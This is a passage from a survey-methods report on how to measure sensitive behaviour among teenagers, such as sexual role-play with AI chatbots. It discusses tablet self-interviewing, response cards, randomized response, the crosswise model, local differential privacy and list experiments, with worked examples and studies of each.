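The researchers reply that correcting for the misunderstandings lowers the tablet's effect by only 2 or 3 points, and that dropping the children who failed an attention check barely changes the results. They also gave every child a test of social desirability, with items such as "Do you always listen to your parents?" Children with tablets were about 7 points less likely to score above the median, so they seem to have been less concerned with making a good impression. The researchers argue that the remaining errors are more likely to be random than deliberate.

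### Envelopes, punched cards and paper forms

Researchers can also hide children's answers from the interviewer by using paper instead of a computer. In *Methods to increase reporting of childhood sexual abuse in surveys*, Barr, Knight and colleagues (2017) had interviewers ask 3,843 Ugandan primary-school pupils, most of them 13 or older, six specific questions about forced sex face to face. Partway through the interview, each child also received a card with a happy face and a sad face and heard one general question, whether anyone had ever forced them to have sex. The child marked the sad face for yes, out of the interviewer's sight, and sealed the card in an envelope.

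Face to face, 42 children (1.1%) reported forced sex. On the cards, 268 did (7.0%). Because every child answered both ways, the two sets of answers can be laid side by side:

| | Sad face on card | No sad face on card | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to interviewer | 35 | 7 | 42 |
| No to interviewer | 233 | 3,568 | 3,801 |
| Total | 268 | 3,575 | 3,843 |

If the cards are correct, the interview had a sensitivity of 35 ÷ 268, or 13%, and a specificity of 3,568 ÷ 3,575, or 99.8%. None of the 105 boys who marked the sad face told the interviewer. Smarrelli and colleagues point out that asking every child both ways may let one answer influence the other.

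In *Nonverbal Response Cards Reduce Socially Desirable Reporting of Violence Among Adolescents*, Harling, Bountogo and colleagues (2021) assigned each of 1,644 respondents aged 12 to 20 in rural Burkina Faso to one of two ways of answering sensitive questions. About half answered aloud. The others held up a laminated card with 42 holes and put a stick through the hole beside their answer. They saw green for yes and red for no, while the interviewer saw only a three-digit code, which an analyst translated later. Respondents could choose among four cards with different layouts, so the interviewer couldn't learn what a position meant. Forced sex was reported by 2.9% of those answering aloud and 5.8% of those using the card, and attempted forced sex by 4.7% and 7.6%. The share who said they had ever had sex hardly differed (16.2% aloud and 15.2% with the card). Fewer respondents reported physical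 assault with the card (27.0%) than aloud (34.5%).

The same approach with older respondents gave smaller relative gains than in Malawi. *Disclosure of Violence against Women and Girls in Senegal* (Peterman, Dione and colleagues, 2024) reports on a survey of 3,430 women and girls aged 15 to 35, about a third of them under 20. Among those who had ever had a partner, 18.9% of the face-to-face group and 26.2% of the ACASI group reported physical or sexual violence by a partner. For sexual harassment or violence by anyone else, the figures were 37.7% and 49.4%. The 16% of the ACASI group who failed a three-question test or didn't want to use the tablet were interviewed face to face instead. The comparison still counts them in the ACASI group, so it understates the effect on those who did use the tablet.

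These experiments all compared a private method with speaking to a person. An older American experiment compared two private methods, which is closer to the situation of a teenager filling in a form alone. In 1998, Charles Turner and colleagues reported in *Science* on an early large test of ACASI with 1,690 males aged 15 to 19. One group answered on paper and the other on a computer with headphones. The computer group reported several stigmatized behaviours at least three times as often. For example, 5.5% reported sex with another male on the computer, compared with 1.5% on paper. Someone might pick up and read a paper form, and a teenager who reads poorly may get lost in it.

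### Is a higher figure a truer one?

Researchers usually treat the method that yields more "yes" answers as the more accurate one. Barr and colleagues do so explicitly, using the card as the standard for judging the interview because they assume that few children would choose to over-report forced sex, given the stigma. That assumption is reasonable for deliberate lies but much weaker for mistakes, which children don't choose to make.

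Park, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Private but Misunderstood?*, tested the assumption with 2,998 adult women in rural Malawi and Liberia, randomly assigning them to answer questions about violence by a partner in face-to-face interviews or by ACASI. They also asked "placebo" questions for which privacy should make no difference, such as whether the woman had been to the market in the past week. Answers differed significantly between the two methods on three of the four placebo questions in Malawi and two of the four in Liberia. On a separate test that everyone took by ACASI, 2–5% of the women answered no to "Are you a woman?", and only 62% in Malawi and 70% in Liberia got all five easy questions right.

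Reports of partner violence rose under ACASI from 20% to 33% in Malawi and from 38% to 42% in Liberia. The researchers can't tell how much of this was candour. If some respondents guess, they will say yes about half the time, which pulls any figure below 50% upwards:

expected share = (1 − share who guess) × share of the others who say yes + share who guess × 0.5

The rarer the experience, the stronger the pull. That fits the larger rise in Malawi, where fewer women had reported violence face to face.

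A more private method can produce a higher rate without making anyone more honest. In the invented population of 10,000 teenagers, 4% admit sexual role-play with a chatbot when asked directly, and the true rate is 8%. Suppose a researcher switches to a more private method and gets 7.8%. One explanation is that the method worked, and 780 of the 800 affected teenagers now admit it. The other is that honesty hasn't changed, and 8.2% of the teenagers are answering at random. In that case, 410 of the 820 random answers are yes, and 4% of the other 9,180 teenagers add another 367. That makes 777, or 7.8%, and 377 of those yeses come from teenagers with no such experience. The researcher can distinguish the two explanations by adding a placebo question, such as whether the teenager has ever been to Antarctica. Practically nobody should say yes under the first explanation, and about 4% would under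 the second.

Even if the errors in the Malawi school trial were random, they could still have distorted its results. Random errors needn't distort a comparison between two groups of pupils who answer by the same method, but they do distort estimates of how common something rare is, and comparisons between two methods if one produces more errors. A child who guesses on both attention checks has a three-in-four chance of failing at least one. The extra failures among tablet users (3.2 percentage points at home and 4.6 at school) therefore suggest that guessing was more common among them by about 4 points at home and 6 at school. The measure of sexual violence counts a yes to any of several questions, so nearly all of these extra guessers could have been counted as reporting it. That would account for about 4 of the 13 points by which the tablet raised reports at home, and 5 of the 17 at school.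 Subtracting the misunderstandings that the counsellors found as well leaves about half of the rise.

Half may be too high or too low. Some children probably fall into both groups, so subtracting both takes off too much. But a child who knows that 1+1 isn't 3 can still misunderstand a question about sex. In Park and colleagues' experiment, even women who passed the easy questions gave different answers to the placebo questions by ACASI. The counsellors could also check only 65% of the reports that didn't involve forced sex. Young Malawian pupils had practice questions and may manage tablets better than rural women with little schooling, but the trial had no placebo questions to check this.

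On 19 of the 46 Ugandan cards that the researchers classed as errors, the child had ticked the sad face, crossed it out and ticked the happy one. Only one child did the reverse. The 19 children may have corrected a slip, in which case others probably made the same slip without noticing, or they may have told the truth and then lost their nerve. But the 233 children who disclosed forced sex only on the card can't all have been mistaken. Of these, 33 (14%) had told the interviewer about some other form of sexual violence, compared with 5% of the children who reported no forced sex either way. If all 233 had marked the wrong face by accident, we would expect about 12 such children.

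In Burkina Faso, guessing can't be the whole explanation either. If about 6% of respondents had guessed, reports of forced sex would have doubled, but reports of physical assault should also have risen slightly. Instead, they fell by 7.5 points. Privacy doesn't explain the fall any better, unless people who answered aloud exaggerated. Harling and colleagues describe the difference in physical violence as not significant in their discussion, although their own test gives p = 0.001. Something about the card other than secrecy seems to have changed the answers. The researchers had one small check on accuracy, since married respondents should all have had sex. Four of about 53 married respondents with cards said they never had, compared with two of about 59 who answered aloud, which is too few to show which method was more accurate.

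Researchers can seldom verify answers about past violence, but they can sometimes verify answers about other secrets. Park and colleagues cite three studies that compared answers about sexual activity with biological tests. All three found more reported sexual activity with self-interviewing, but the tests gave mixed evidence that those answers were more accurate.

A 2010 study by Virginia Delaney-Black and colleagues compared what high-risk urban teenagers in the United States said about their cocaine use with tests of their hair. The tests detected use 52 times as often as the teenagers admitted it. The teenagers knew that their hair would be tested and that a certificate of confidentiality, a legal protection against demands for research data, covered their answers. Some of the cocaine may have got into their hair from smoke or surfaces at home, so the ratio probably overstates how often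 they lied. Their parents, who had the same protection, also reported far less use than their hair tests showed.

Together with the Ugandan cards, this suggests that ordinary questioning can miss most cases, even when researchers offer real legal protection. But it doesn't justify a general correction factor. A researcher who applied the Ugandan sensitivity of 13% to the invented teenagers would divide 4% by 0.13 and conclude that 31% had engaged in sexual role-play with a chatbot, nearly four times the true figure.

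### What carries over to chatbot surveys

Most chatbot surveys are already completed online without an interviewer, so the gap between face-to-face and tablet responses in Malawi or Senegal is of little use for judging what these surveys still miss. Turner's comparison of paper forms with questions played through headphones is more relevant. It suggests that even a form a teenager completes alone can be made more private.

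Where children take the survey may matter more. Malawian children using tablets reported about 4 points less sexual violence when surveyed at home than at school, even though the people who had hurt them were at school. With chatbots, teenagers often fear their own parents. Using a tablet at school would keep the survey away from their parents, but pupils would also need to believe that the school won't see their answers. That is harder to believe on a school laptop or when the next pupil can see the screen.

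Teenagers aged 13 to 17 should find a tablet easier to use than 8-year-olds do, but they may be more likely to give joke answers, and privacy protects those who do. Any chatbot survey that compares a private method with a less private one needs placebo questions alongside the sensitive ones. Without them, a higher reported rate could reflect more honesty, more confusion or more joking.

### What researchers can honestly promise

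A child can answer a survey in private without being anonymous. A survey is anonymous if nobody, including the researchers, can connect an answer to a person. It is confidential if the researchers can make that connection but promise not to reveal it, usually with exceptions. Children may not see the difference, and the experiments whose methods looked most private were only confidential. In Malawi, answers were linked to the child within the same visit, because every child who reported forced sex had to meet a counsellor, including those who had declined counselling. In Uganda, once the child was out of view, the interviewer wrote the child's identification number on the sealed envelope, which let the team discuss each case and look for help. A child who had relied on the seal might still feel deceived on learning this.

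A panel company knows who its members are, so an online survey that it runs can be anonymous to the researchers but not to the company. Even a file without names may identify a respondent if it contains age, sex, school and an unusual answer. An honest introduction would tell teenagers who can see what, including whether a parent can see their answers.

US federal rules on research with children generally require a parent's permission and the child's own agreement, called assent. An ethics board can waive the parent's permission if the risk is minimal and the study could not practicably go ahead otherwise, or if asking the parent would not protect the child, as with neglected or abused children. In the second case, the researchers must provide another protection. The Ugandan team used a lighter form of consent, in which head teachers and pupils agreed, and parents received letters and could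 withdraw their child. Of the sampled pupils, 92% took part. In Malawi, where interviewers went to each home for a caregiver's consent, only 14 parents of 6,009 children refused.

Requiring parental consent can distort the sample of a chatbot survey, which is a reason to waive it or to describe the survey truthfully but in general terms. The Senegalese survey was presented as being about health and wellbeing, and the subject of violence was introduced only in the interview. But a parent who doesn't know about the survey can't help if it upsets the child, and giving a description that is too general hardly counts as asking permission.

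Researchers also can't promise to keep everything secret. In many places, the law requires certain adults to report suspected child abuse to the authorities. Whether this duty covers researchers varies, even between US states, and a certificate of confidentiality doesn't cancel it. Sexual role-play with a chatbot has no human abuser, so by itself it probably won't trigger the duty in most places. The answer to a follow-up question might, for instance if a girl explains that she talks to the chatbot about an uncle who touches her. Even where no law requires researchers to report a teenager's suicide plan, an ethics board will usually expect them to have a procedure for responding.

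A truthful warning that answers may lead to a referral may keep at-risk children from disclosing harm. Barr and colleagues told pupils beforehand that they would have to refer anyone whose safety seemed at risk, and they suspect that this discouraged some from disclosing, especially those who feared retaliation or depended on the abuser. Full anonymity removes that fear, but it also prevents counsellors from contacting children who may need help.

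Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 invented teenagers, or 2%, have told a chatbot that they want to kill themselves. In an anonymous survey, 150 of them say so, which gives an estimate of 1.5%. In a confidential survey with a clear warning, only 80 do, which gives an estimate of 0.8%. The anonymous survey gives the better estimate, but its researchers can't tell which 150 teenagers may be in danger. In the confidential survey, researchers can reach the 80 who disclosed but not the other 120. Leaving out the warning might produce both more disclosures and more referrals, but it would mislead the teenagers and give them good reason to lie in the next survey.

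Researchers can offer some help without knowing who disclosed what. In Senegal, every participant received a card listing local services and a national hotline, whatever she had disclosed. If she couldn't safely keep the card, the interviewer gave her the information aloud. The Ugandan team offered all pupils group counselling, so those who had disclosed only on the survey card could come without identifying themselves. In Malawi, all children could see a counsellor straight after the survey, and 26% of them did, including those who were required to. If the same share of the 200 invented teenagers accepted such an offer, 52 would get help in a survey that recorded no names. An anonymous online questionnaire could also end with a separate form where teenagers can leave a number to request a call, without linking it to their answers.

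Offers like these matter for ordinary participants too. Across the four countries Zhu and colleagues studied, between 2.0% and 17.5% of young people found the questions upsetting or stressful, with higher odds among those who reported sexual violence. More than 93% in each country still thought taking part was worthwhile. This is some reassurance about asking, but everyone who answered had agreed to an interview about their lives. None of the 14 studies in Tanton and colleagues' review reported on safety or on what the young people thought of the method.

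None of these experiments varied the warning itself, so its effect on disclosure is unknown. A researcher could measure it by randomly giving half of the teenagers an anonymous questionnaire and the other half a confidential one with a full warning, and offering everyone the same help. This would not require deceiving anyone. With the invented disclosure rates of 1.5% and 0.8%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 3,600 teenagers in each half.

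## Randomized response and the crosswise model

If the meaning of a teenager's answer depends on a fact that only the teenager knows, a researcher can't interpret it even if they know the teenager's name. The statistician Stanley Warner published the first question of this kind in 1965, and survey researchers call his method and its descendants randomized response. One "yes" doesn't show that a teenager had sexual role-play with a chatbot, but researchers can use a thousand answers to estimate how many did. Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2021) point out in *Functionality of the Crosswise Model for Assessing Sensitive or Transgressive Behavior* that the method also protects researchers who would have to report individual cases, because they can't identify any. But as with an anonymous survey, they also can't find a teenager who needs help.

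### Warner's spinner

For example, a teenager could be given a spinner with three quarters of its face marked A and one quarter marked B. Statement A is "I had sexual role-play with a chatbot in the past 30 days", and statement B is "I did not have sexual role-play with a chatbot in the past 30 days". The teenager spins where nobody can see, then says "yes" if the statement it lands on is true and "no" if it is false. A "yes" may come from a teenager who had role-play and landed on A, or from one who had none and landed on B. *Do they really wash their hands?*, a study of hygiene during the pandemic, explains the same procedure with questions about using a cheat sheet in an exam.

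The researcher doesn't know where any one spinner landed but does know the probability p of landing on A. If L is the share of respondents who say "yes", then

L = p × prevalence + (1 − p) × (1 − prevalence)

and solving for the prevalence gives

prevalence = (L + p − 1) ÷ (2p − 1)

In the invented population, 800 of the 10,000 teenagers had engaged in sexual role-play with a chatbot. If everyone spins and follows the instructions, 600 of the 800 land on A and say "yes". A quarter of the other 9,200 land on B, so 2,300 of them also say "yes". That makes 2,900 yeses, so L is 0.29, and the formula gives (0.29 + 0.75 − 1) ÷ (1.5 − 1) = 0.08, the true 8%. With p = 0.5 the formula would divide by zero, because both groups would say "yes" equally often and the answers would carry no information.

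The spinner adds noise to the estimate. For n respondents,

variance = L(1 − L) ÷ (n × (2p − 1)²)

The variance of the estimate is the ordinary sampling variance, prevalence × (1 − prevalence) ÷ n, plus p(1 − p) ÷ (n × (2p − 1)²), which comes from the spinner alone. With 1,000 teenagers and p = 0.75, the two parts are 0.000074 and 0.00075. The standard error is the square root of their sum, about 2.9 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. Reducing it to one point would take about 8,200 respondents from a large population. Even if all 10,000 invented teenagers took part, the spinner would still produce a standard error of about 0.9 points.

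Whether Warner's design is worth its added noise depends on how many teenagers would lie if asked directly. If half of the affected teenagers deny it, a direct question to 1,000 teenagers has a typical error of 4.0 points, nearly all of it bias, compared with 2.9 for Warner's design. The two methods are equally accurate at about 490 respondents, and below that the direct question is more accurate. If only one in four denied it, the break-even point would be about 1,900 respondents. Researchers planning a survey don't know the rate of denial, so they can't be sure which method will be more accurate.

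### Forced answers and unrelated questions

Later designs reduce noise but protect respondents less than Warner's does. In a forced-response design, which Sagoe and colleagues trace to Robert Boruch, the teenager secretly rolls a die. Anyone who rolls a 1 must say "yes", anyone who rolls a 6 must say "no", and everyone else answers the question about role-play truthfully. The expected share of yeses is 1/6 + 4/6 × prevalence, so the researcher estimates prevalence by subtracting 1/6 from the observed share and dividing by 4/6.

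The unrelated-question design, developed by Bernard Greenberg and colleagues, replaces Warner's statement B with a harmless question. The spinner directs three quarters of the teenagers to the question about role-play and the rest to a question such as "Is your friend's birthday in January, February or March?", to which about a quarter should say "yes". To estimate the share who would say "yes" to the role-play question, the researcher subtracts the yeses that the birthday question should produce (0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25%) from the total percentage of yeses and divides by 0.75.

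| Design | Share saying "yes" | Standard error with 1,000 respondents (points) | Chance that a "yes" comes from an affected teenager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, everyone honest | 8% | 0.9 | 100% |
| Unrelated question | 12% | 1.4 | 53% |
| Forced response with a die | 22% | 2.0 | 30% |
| Warner's spinner, p = 0.75 | 29% | 2.9 | 21% |

With less noise, each answer reveals more. A parent who saw a "yes" in the unrelated-question survey and suspected role-play would be right more often than not. Changing the spinner in Warner's design involves the same trade-off. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts the standard error from 7.8 to 1.5 points, but it raises the share of "yes" respondents who are affected from 12% to 44%. Sagoe and colleagues recommend a p between 0.7 and 0.8, or equivalently between 0.2 and 0.3.

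### A birthday in place of the spinner

A teenager filling in a form on a phone has no spinner, and one drawn on the screen could record where it landed. Walzenbach and Hinz (2019), in *Pouring water into wine*, add that a respondent whom nobody is watching may not bother to roll a real die. The crosswise model, which Yu, Tian and Tang proposed in 2008, uses a fact the respondent already knows instead. A version for teenagers might begin by asking them to think of a friend whose birthday they know, without naming the friend, and then show two questions:

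- Is this friend's birthday between 1 April and 31 December?
- In the past 30 days, have you had sexual role-play with an AI chatbot, such as Character.AI or ChatGPT?

The teenager ticks one of two boxes, "My two answers are the same (both yes or both no)" or "My two answers are different", without answering either question separately. About three quarters of birthdays fall in those nine months, so p is 0.75. L is now the share who tick "same", and the formulas for the prevalence and its variance don't change. In the invented population, 600 affected teenagers would answer yes to both questions and 2,300 unaffected ones would answer no to both, so 29% again tick "same".

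In 35 of the 45 studies that Sagoe and colleagues reviewed, the harmless question was about the birthday of the respondent, a relative or an acquaintance. With minors, the respondent's own birthday and a parent's are poor choices. A mother who sees that her son ticked "same" can use either birthday to work out his answer to the sensitive question. Survey companies also usually have their members' dates of birth. A friend's birthday avoids both problems, as long as the teenager picks the friend before seeing the questions and doesn't tell anyone which friend it was.

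The estimate also depends on an accurate p. If 76% of the chosen friends had birthdays in those months instead of 75%, the estimate would be 6.3% instead of 8%. The nine months contain 275 of the year's 365 days, or 75.3%, but births are not spread evenly over the year, so it is better to take p from birth records.

Sagoe and colleagues see an advantage in having no obviously safe answer, since either box could hide a "yes". Respondents probably won't notice that "same" is the riskier answer, but with p = 0.75, 21% of those who tick it are affected, compared with 3% of those who tick "different".

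### Respondents who don't follow the instructions

Every calculation so far assumes that respondents follow the instructions, but some refuse to say "yes" even when the die requires it. Walzenbach and Hinz cite a 1982 experiment in which researchers secretly controlled the randomizing device and found that between 4% and 26% of respondents ignored instructions to give a seemingly embarrassing answer. A teenager who has never engaged in sexual role-play with a chatbot may be especially unwilling to say "yes" to a question about it because of a die roll.

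Randomized response can underestimate prevalence if even a tenth of respondents refuse to say "yes." Suppose a quarter of the 10,000 invented teenagers land on the spinner's instruction to say "yes" and the rest land on the instruction to answer truthfully, but 1,000 of them, 200 of whom are affected, say "no" wherever it lands. The 600 affected teenagers who comply all say "yes," as do a quarter of the 8,400 unaffected teenagers who comply, so 27% of the sample says "yes." The ordinary formula then gives (0.27 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or 2.7%, which is further from the true 8% than the 4% from the direct question.

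Researchers can estimate the share of refusers by splitting the sample at random. For the other half, the spinner tells three quarters to say "yes", and 69% do. If a is the share of compliant affected teenagers and h the share of compliant unaffected ones, then

0.27 = a + 0.25h and 0.69 = a + 0.75h

which gives h = 0.84 and a = 0.06. The remaining 10% must be refusing. The researcher still can't tell how many of the refusers had role-play, so the prevalence could be anywhere from 6% to 16%. Ostapczuk, Musch and Moshagen used a cheating-detection design in 2011 to study patients who don't take their medicines as prescribed.

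The crosswise model discourages refusal because neither box is labelled "no", but respondents can still tick at random. Random tickers choose "same" half the time, which pulls the estimate towards 50%, as guessing does in a tablet survey. If 10% of the invented teenagers tick at random, the estimate is 0.9 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 12.2%. This is 4.2 points too high, a slightly larger bias than the 4 points by which concealment lowers the direct question's estimate. With 1,000 respondents, the crosswise model loses its advantage over the direct question once about 7% tick at random.

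### Tests against known answers

As with tablets and cards, researchers first judged the crosswise model by whether it produced more admissions than a direct question. It usually did, but random ticking could have had the same effect. *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research* (Höglinger and Diekmann, 2017) therefore asked 1,685 members of a German online panel about two things that almost none of them could have experienced, receiving a donated organ and having Chagas disease, a parasitic infection found mainly in Latin America. A randomly chosen third answered directly. None reported a transplant, and two people reported the disease. The crosswise estimates were 8% for transplants and 5% for the disease.

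If random ticking alone caused these false cases, 16% of respondents must have ticked at random on the organ question and 10% on the disease question. Höglinger and Diekmann tested several explanations, including people who sped through the instructions and birthday-type questions that didn't produce the expected share of yes answers, but each accounted for only some of the errors. In the same survey, the crosswise estimate of excessive drinking was 12 points higher than the direct one. Without the two impossible items, the higher estimate would have looked like a result of more honest answers.

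Walzenbach and Hinz asked residents of Konstanz, Germany, whether they had given blood in the past year. Giving blood is admirable and rare, so more honest answers should lower the estimate, while random ticking should raise it. Of the 485 people asked directly, 11.1% said they had given blood. The crosswise estimate, from another 855 people, was 18.1%. Red Cross records suggested a true figure of about 4%. Walzenbach and Hinz calculated that 17.8% of crosswise respondents must have ticked at random if the direct figure was right, and 30.1% if the Red Cross figure was.

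The excess appeared only in the online questionnaires. The crosswise estimate was 22% online and 4% on paper, although the people who chose paper may have differed in other ways. Teenagers answer most chatbot surveys online.

In *More is not always better* (2018), Höglinger and Jann individually checked 6,505 people's answers against whether they had cheated in a game. Neither forced response nor the unrelated-question design reduced false answers. According to Sagoe and colleagues, the crosswise model came closer than direct questions to the true cheating rate in a prediction game but did worse in a dice game. In the prediction game, direct questions classified more people correctly overall.

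Two pooled analyses are more favourable to the crosswise model. Schnell and Thomas, in *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model*, compared 141 estimates and found that crosswise estimates were on average 4.88 percentage points higher than direct ones, with a smaller gap in samples of the general population. Sagoe and colleagues compared 89 items and found an average increase that would raise a direct estimate of 4% to about 10%. The increase was larger for more sensitive subjects and disappeared where about half of respondents admitted the behaviour directly, which they took as support for the method.

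The measure of sensitivity was the distance of the direct estimate from 50%. Random ticking would produce the same pattern, because it raises a low estimate substantially and leaves an estimate of 50% unchanged. If 14% of respondents ticked at random and nobody became more honest, a direct estimate of 4% would also rise to about 10%. Only eight of the 45 studies had assessed the effect of respondents ignoring the instructions.

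Some of the gains may be real. *Nothing but the truth?* (Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch, 2021) surveyed 1,946 university students about a sensitive road-traffic behaviour and instructed some of them to "fake good". The instruction badly distorted the direct answers but left the crosswise estimate unchanged. That is good evidence that the method is hard to manipulate, though the instruction would also have no effect on people who tick at random. *More than random responding* tries to separate real gains in honesty from random answers and concludes that there are real gains. For a behaviour with a prevalence as low as 8%, however, the false positives that Höglinger and Diekmann found are about as large as the underreporting the method is supposed to remove.

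### Corrections for careless answers

Researchers can use an impossible item to correct for random answers as well as detect them. Suppose the survey also asks the placebo question about Antarctica, in crosswise form and with a different friend's birthday. If 10% of respondents tick at random, the estimate for that question will be 5%. The researcher doubles this to get the share answering at random, then corrects the chatbot estimate: (0.122 − 0.05) ÷ 0.9 = 0.08. *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents* (2020) develops a correction based on such zero-prevalence items and provides software for it.

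The correction assumes that respondents are equally careless on both questions, but a teenager may answer a question about Antarctica carelessly and one about sex attentively. The estimate of carelessness also has its own standard error. With 1,000 invented teenagers, the correction raises the survey's standard error from 2.9 to about 4.1 points, so the corrected crosswise survey is no more accurate than a direct question when half of the affected teenagers lie. It needs more than about 1,050 respondents to do better.

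Asking people whether they ticked at random is simpler but less reliable. Schnapp's *Sensitive Question Techniques and Careless Responding* adjusted the estimates for random ticking that respondents admitted. Sagoe and colleagues report that in that survey of 103 people, the crosswise model produced false estimates of 2%, 5% and 21% for three diseases that nobody should have had, while at most 6.8% admitted random answers. About 42% of respondents would have had to tick at random to explain the 21%, although much of the excess could be chance in a sample that small.

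*Detecting nonadherence without loss in efficiency* (Heck, Hoffmann and Moshagen, 2018) extends the crosswise model by splitting the sample. Half of the teenagers would get the April-to-December birthday question and the other half a January-to-March one. If everyone follows the instructions, both halves give an estimate of 8%. If 10% tick "different" every time, one half gives 2.2% and the other 22.2%, so the researcher can tell that some teenagers didn't follow the instructions. But if 10% tick at random, both halves give 12.2%, so the check doesn't detect them. A chatbot survey would need both the split sample and the impossible item.

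### Tests with school-age respondents

No published survey appears to have used randomized response or the crosswise model to ask minors about chatbots. None of the 45 studies in Sagoe and colleagues' review concerned chatbots, and their search ended in March 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Teenagers have answered questions in these formats on other subjects.

In a study of iron supplements among 1,740 Iranian schoolgirls, 72.4% reported a high or very high understanding of the crosswise instructions, and 67.3% had high or very high trust in their confidentiality. In another study, 401 German pupils found the crosswise question harder to understand than a direct one but more private. Sagoe and colleagues' review includes both studies. Walzenbach and Hinz cite a study by Dirk Enzmann in which 13.3% of pupils admitted ticking at random. At that rate, the survey of invented teenagers would produce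 an estimate of 13.6%, and more pupils probably ticked at random than admitted it.

Paweenbampen (2017), in *Comparing the Prevalence Estimate of Sensitive Issue via Difference Questioning Techniques*, randomly gave 720 students at four Bangkok schools one of three anonymous questionnaires about sexual behaviour. Students returned them by dropping them into a box, and the analysis covers the 527 students aged 15 to 17 who returned complete questionnaires. In the crosswise version, students compared each statement about sexual behaviour with "I was born in January, February or March". Another version used the triangular model, in which one box means "no to both statements" and the other means "yes to at least one".

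| Questionnaire | Students | Moderately sensitive items | Highly sensitive items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 182 | 61% | 30% |
| Crosswise | 179 | 54% | 27% |
| Triangular | 166 | 44% | 27% |

Neither indirect method produced more admissions than the direct questions. Paweenbampen suggests that students had little reason to hide the moderately sensitive behaviour, which included reading books about sex education. The triangular figure may also be low because students who wanted to be safe ticked "no to both", which clears them completely.

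Girls reported highly sensitive behaviour less often in the crosswise version (8%) than directly (16%), whereas random ticking would have made the crosswise figure higher. Paweenbampen treats this difference as statistically significant, but the test's formula leaves out the noise from the birthday statement. Only 79 girls answered the crosswise version, which gives a standard error of about 10 points for a single question. The study is too small to show whether the method helps, but it gives no sign of a large hidden group that anonymous paper forms had missed.

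Other Thai researchers have simplified the task. *A survey of sensitive behavior of upper secondary school students* (Na Ranong and Kornpetpanee, 2016) used a harmless question to divide 415 students into two groups. Those who said "yes" drew at random between the sensitive question and the harmless one. The rest drew between the sensitive question and a "blank" that told them what to answer. The estimates were 32.7% for sexual behaviour, 30.1% for dishonesty such as cheating in exams, 21.5% for gambling and 15.7% for drug use, mostly alcohol and tobacco. These figures look plausible, but that is weak evidence that they are accurate, because the crosswise figure for drinking in Höglinger and Diekmann's survey also looked plausible.

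The study closest in subject to sexual role-play, *Measuring inappropriate sexual behavior among university students*, surveyed older respondents. In it, 754 Spanish students answered by randomized response and 492 answered directly. The randomized-response group reported significantly more occasions on which they had failed to restrain inappropriate sexual behaviour. A teenager who fears losing a phone might benefit more from the protection than a university student does, or might find the procedure too much trouble.

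### When the device does the randomizing

A phone can apply Warner's method without asking its owner anything. Software on the device checks whether the past 30 days included sexual role-play with a chatbot and records 1 for yes or 0 for no. It then flips the digit with probability 0.25 and sends only the result. If the server receives ones from 29% of devices, the same formula gives an estimated prevalence of 8%. Computer scientists call this local differential privacy. Google began using a version in its Chrome browser in 2014, and Apple has used one to learn which emoji people type.

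ε-local differential privacy limits how much a report can reveal by requiring that no report be more than e^ε times as likely under one true status as under another. With the probabilities above, an affected teenager's device sends a 1 with probability 0.75 and an unaffected teenager's with probability 0.25. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. A smaller ε means stronger protection and more noise.

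The noise that makes a survey of 1,000 teenagers imprecise matters little on a large platform. With a million minors' devices, the standard error is 0.09 percentage points. The platform could protect privacy far more by setting p = 0.525. A report of 1 would then raise the chance that the device's owner had engaged in sexual role-play only from 8% to 8.8%, and the standard error would be about one percentage point. Using software also avoids the errors that occur when teenagers misunderstand the instructions or say "no" out of fear.

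Repeated reports weaken the guarantee. If a device reports every month with fresh noise, twelve ones in a row are 3¹², or about 530,000, times as likely from a teenager who had role-play every month as from one who never did. The device can reuse its first noisy digit, but then its reports can't track changes in behaviour. If it draws a new digit whenever the teenager's behaviour changes, a switch in the digit can reveal that change. A platform could instead collect only one report from each device, using a new random group of devices every month.

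The method also does little to hide a conversation from a company that already stores it. It suits a phone manufacturer, a browser or a chatbot that runs entirely on the device, because the text can stay there. Even then, a teenager must trust software that reads private chats and adds noise nobody can see, so outsiders would need to inspect the code. Mistakes in labelling the chats would remain in the results however many devices took part.

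## List experiments

A list experiment hides a teenager's answer to a sensitive question in a total. The researcher randomly splits respondents into two groups, gives one a list of harmless items and gives the other the same list plus the sensitive item. Respondents report how many items apply to them, but not which. Judith Droitcour Miller introduced the method in 1984, and some researchers call it the item count technique. Respondents only have to count up to five items and don't need a spinner, die or friend's birthday to randomise their answers. However, the estimates are so noisy that a survey of ordinary size can miss a behaviour that one in twelve teenagers has engaged in.

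### A list for teenagers

A survey might ask, "How many of these have you done in the past 30 days? Please give only the number."

- Wrote a message and deleted it before sending it
- Muted a group chat
- Looked up a word you had pretended to know
- Wrote a poem on your phone
- Had sexual role-play with an AI chatbot, such as Character.AI or ChatGPT

One half of the teenagers, the control group, would see the list without the chatbot item. If a girl in the other half, the treatment group, answers "3", nobody who sees her answer can tell whether she counted the chatbot. The researcher can still estimate the share for the whole group, because random assignment makes the two halves alike on average in everything else:

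prevalence = mean count with the sensitive item − mean count without it

Suppose each harmless item applies to half of the 10,000 invented teenagers, independently of the others. The 5,000 in the control group report 10,000 items in total, a mean of 2.00. The 5,000 in the treatment group also report 10,000 harmless items, plus 400 cases of sexual role-play, for a mean of 2.08. The difference is 0.08, which gives an estimated prevalence of 8%.

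Like the birthday in the crosswise model, the harmless items should be facts that a parent doesn't know. If they were about owning a dog or playing football, a father could subtract the ones he knew to be true from the child's count. Parents seldom know about the four items above. Those items also concern phones and messages, so the chatbot item stands out less.

Lépine, Treibich and d'Exelle (2020), in *Nothing but the truth: Consistency and efficiency of the list experiment method*, made similar choices in a survey of women in Burkina Faso. They placed a statement about violence by a partner among statements about family planning, including one that most women would accept (contraception can reduce the number of pregnancies) and one that most would reject (the same condom can be reused several times).

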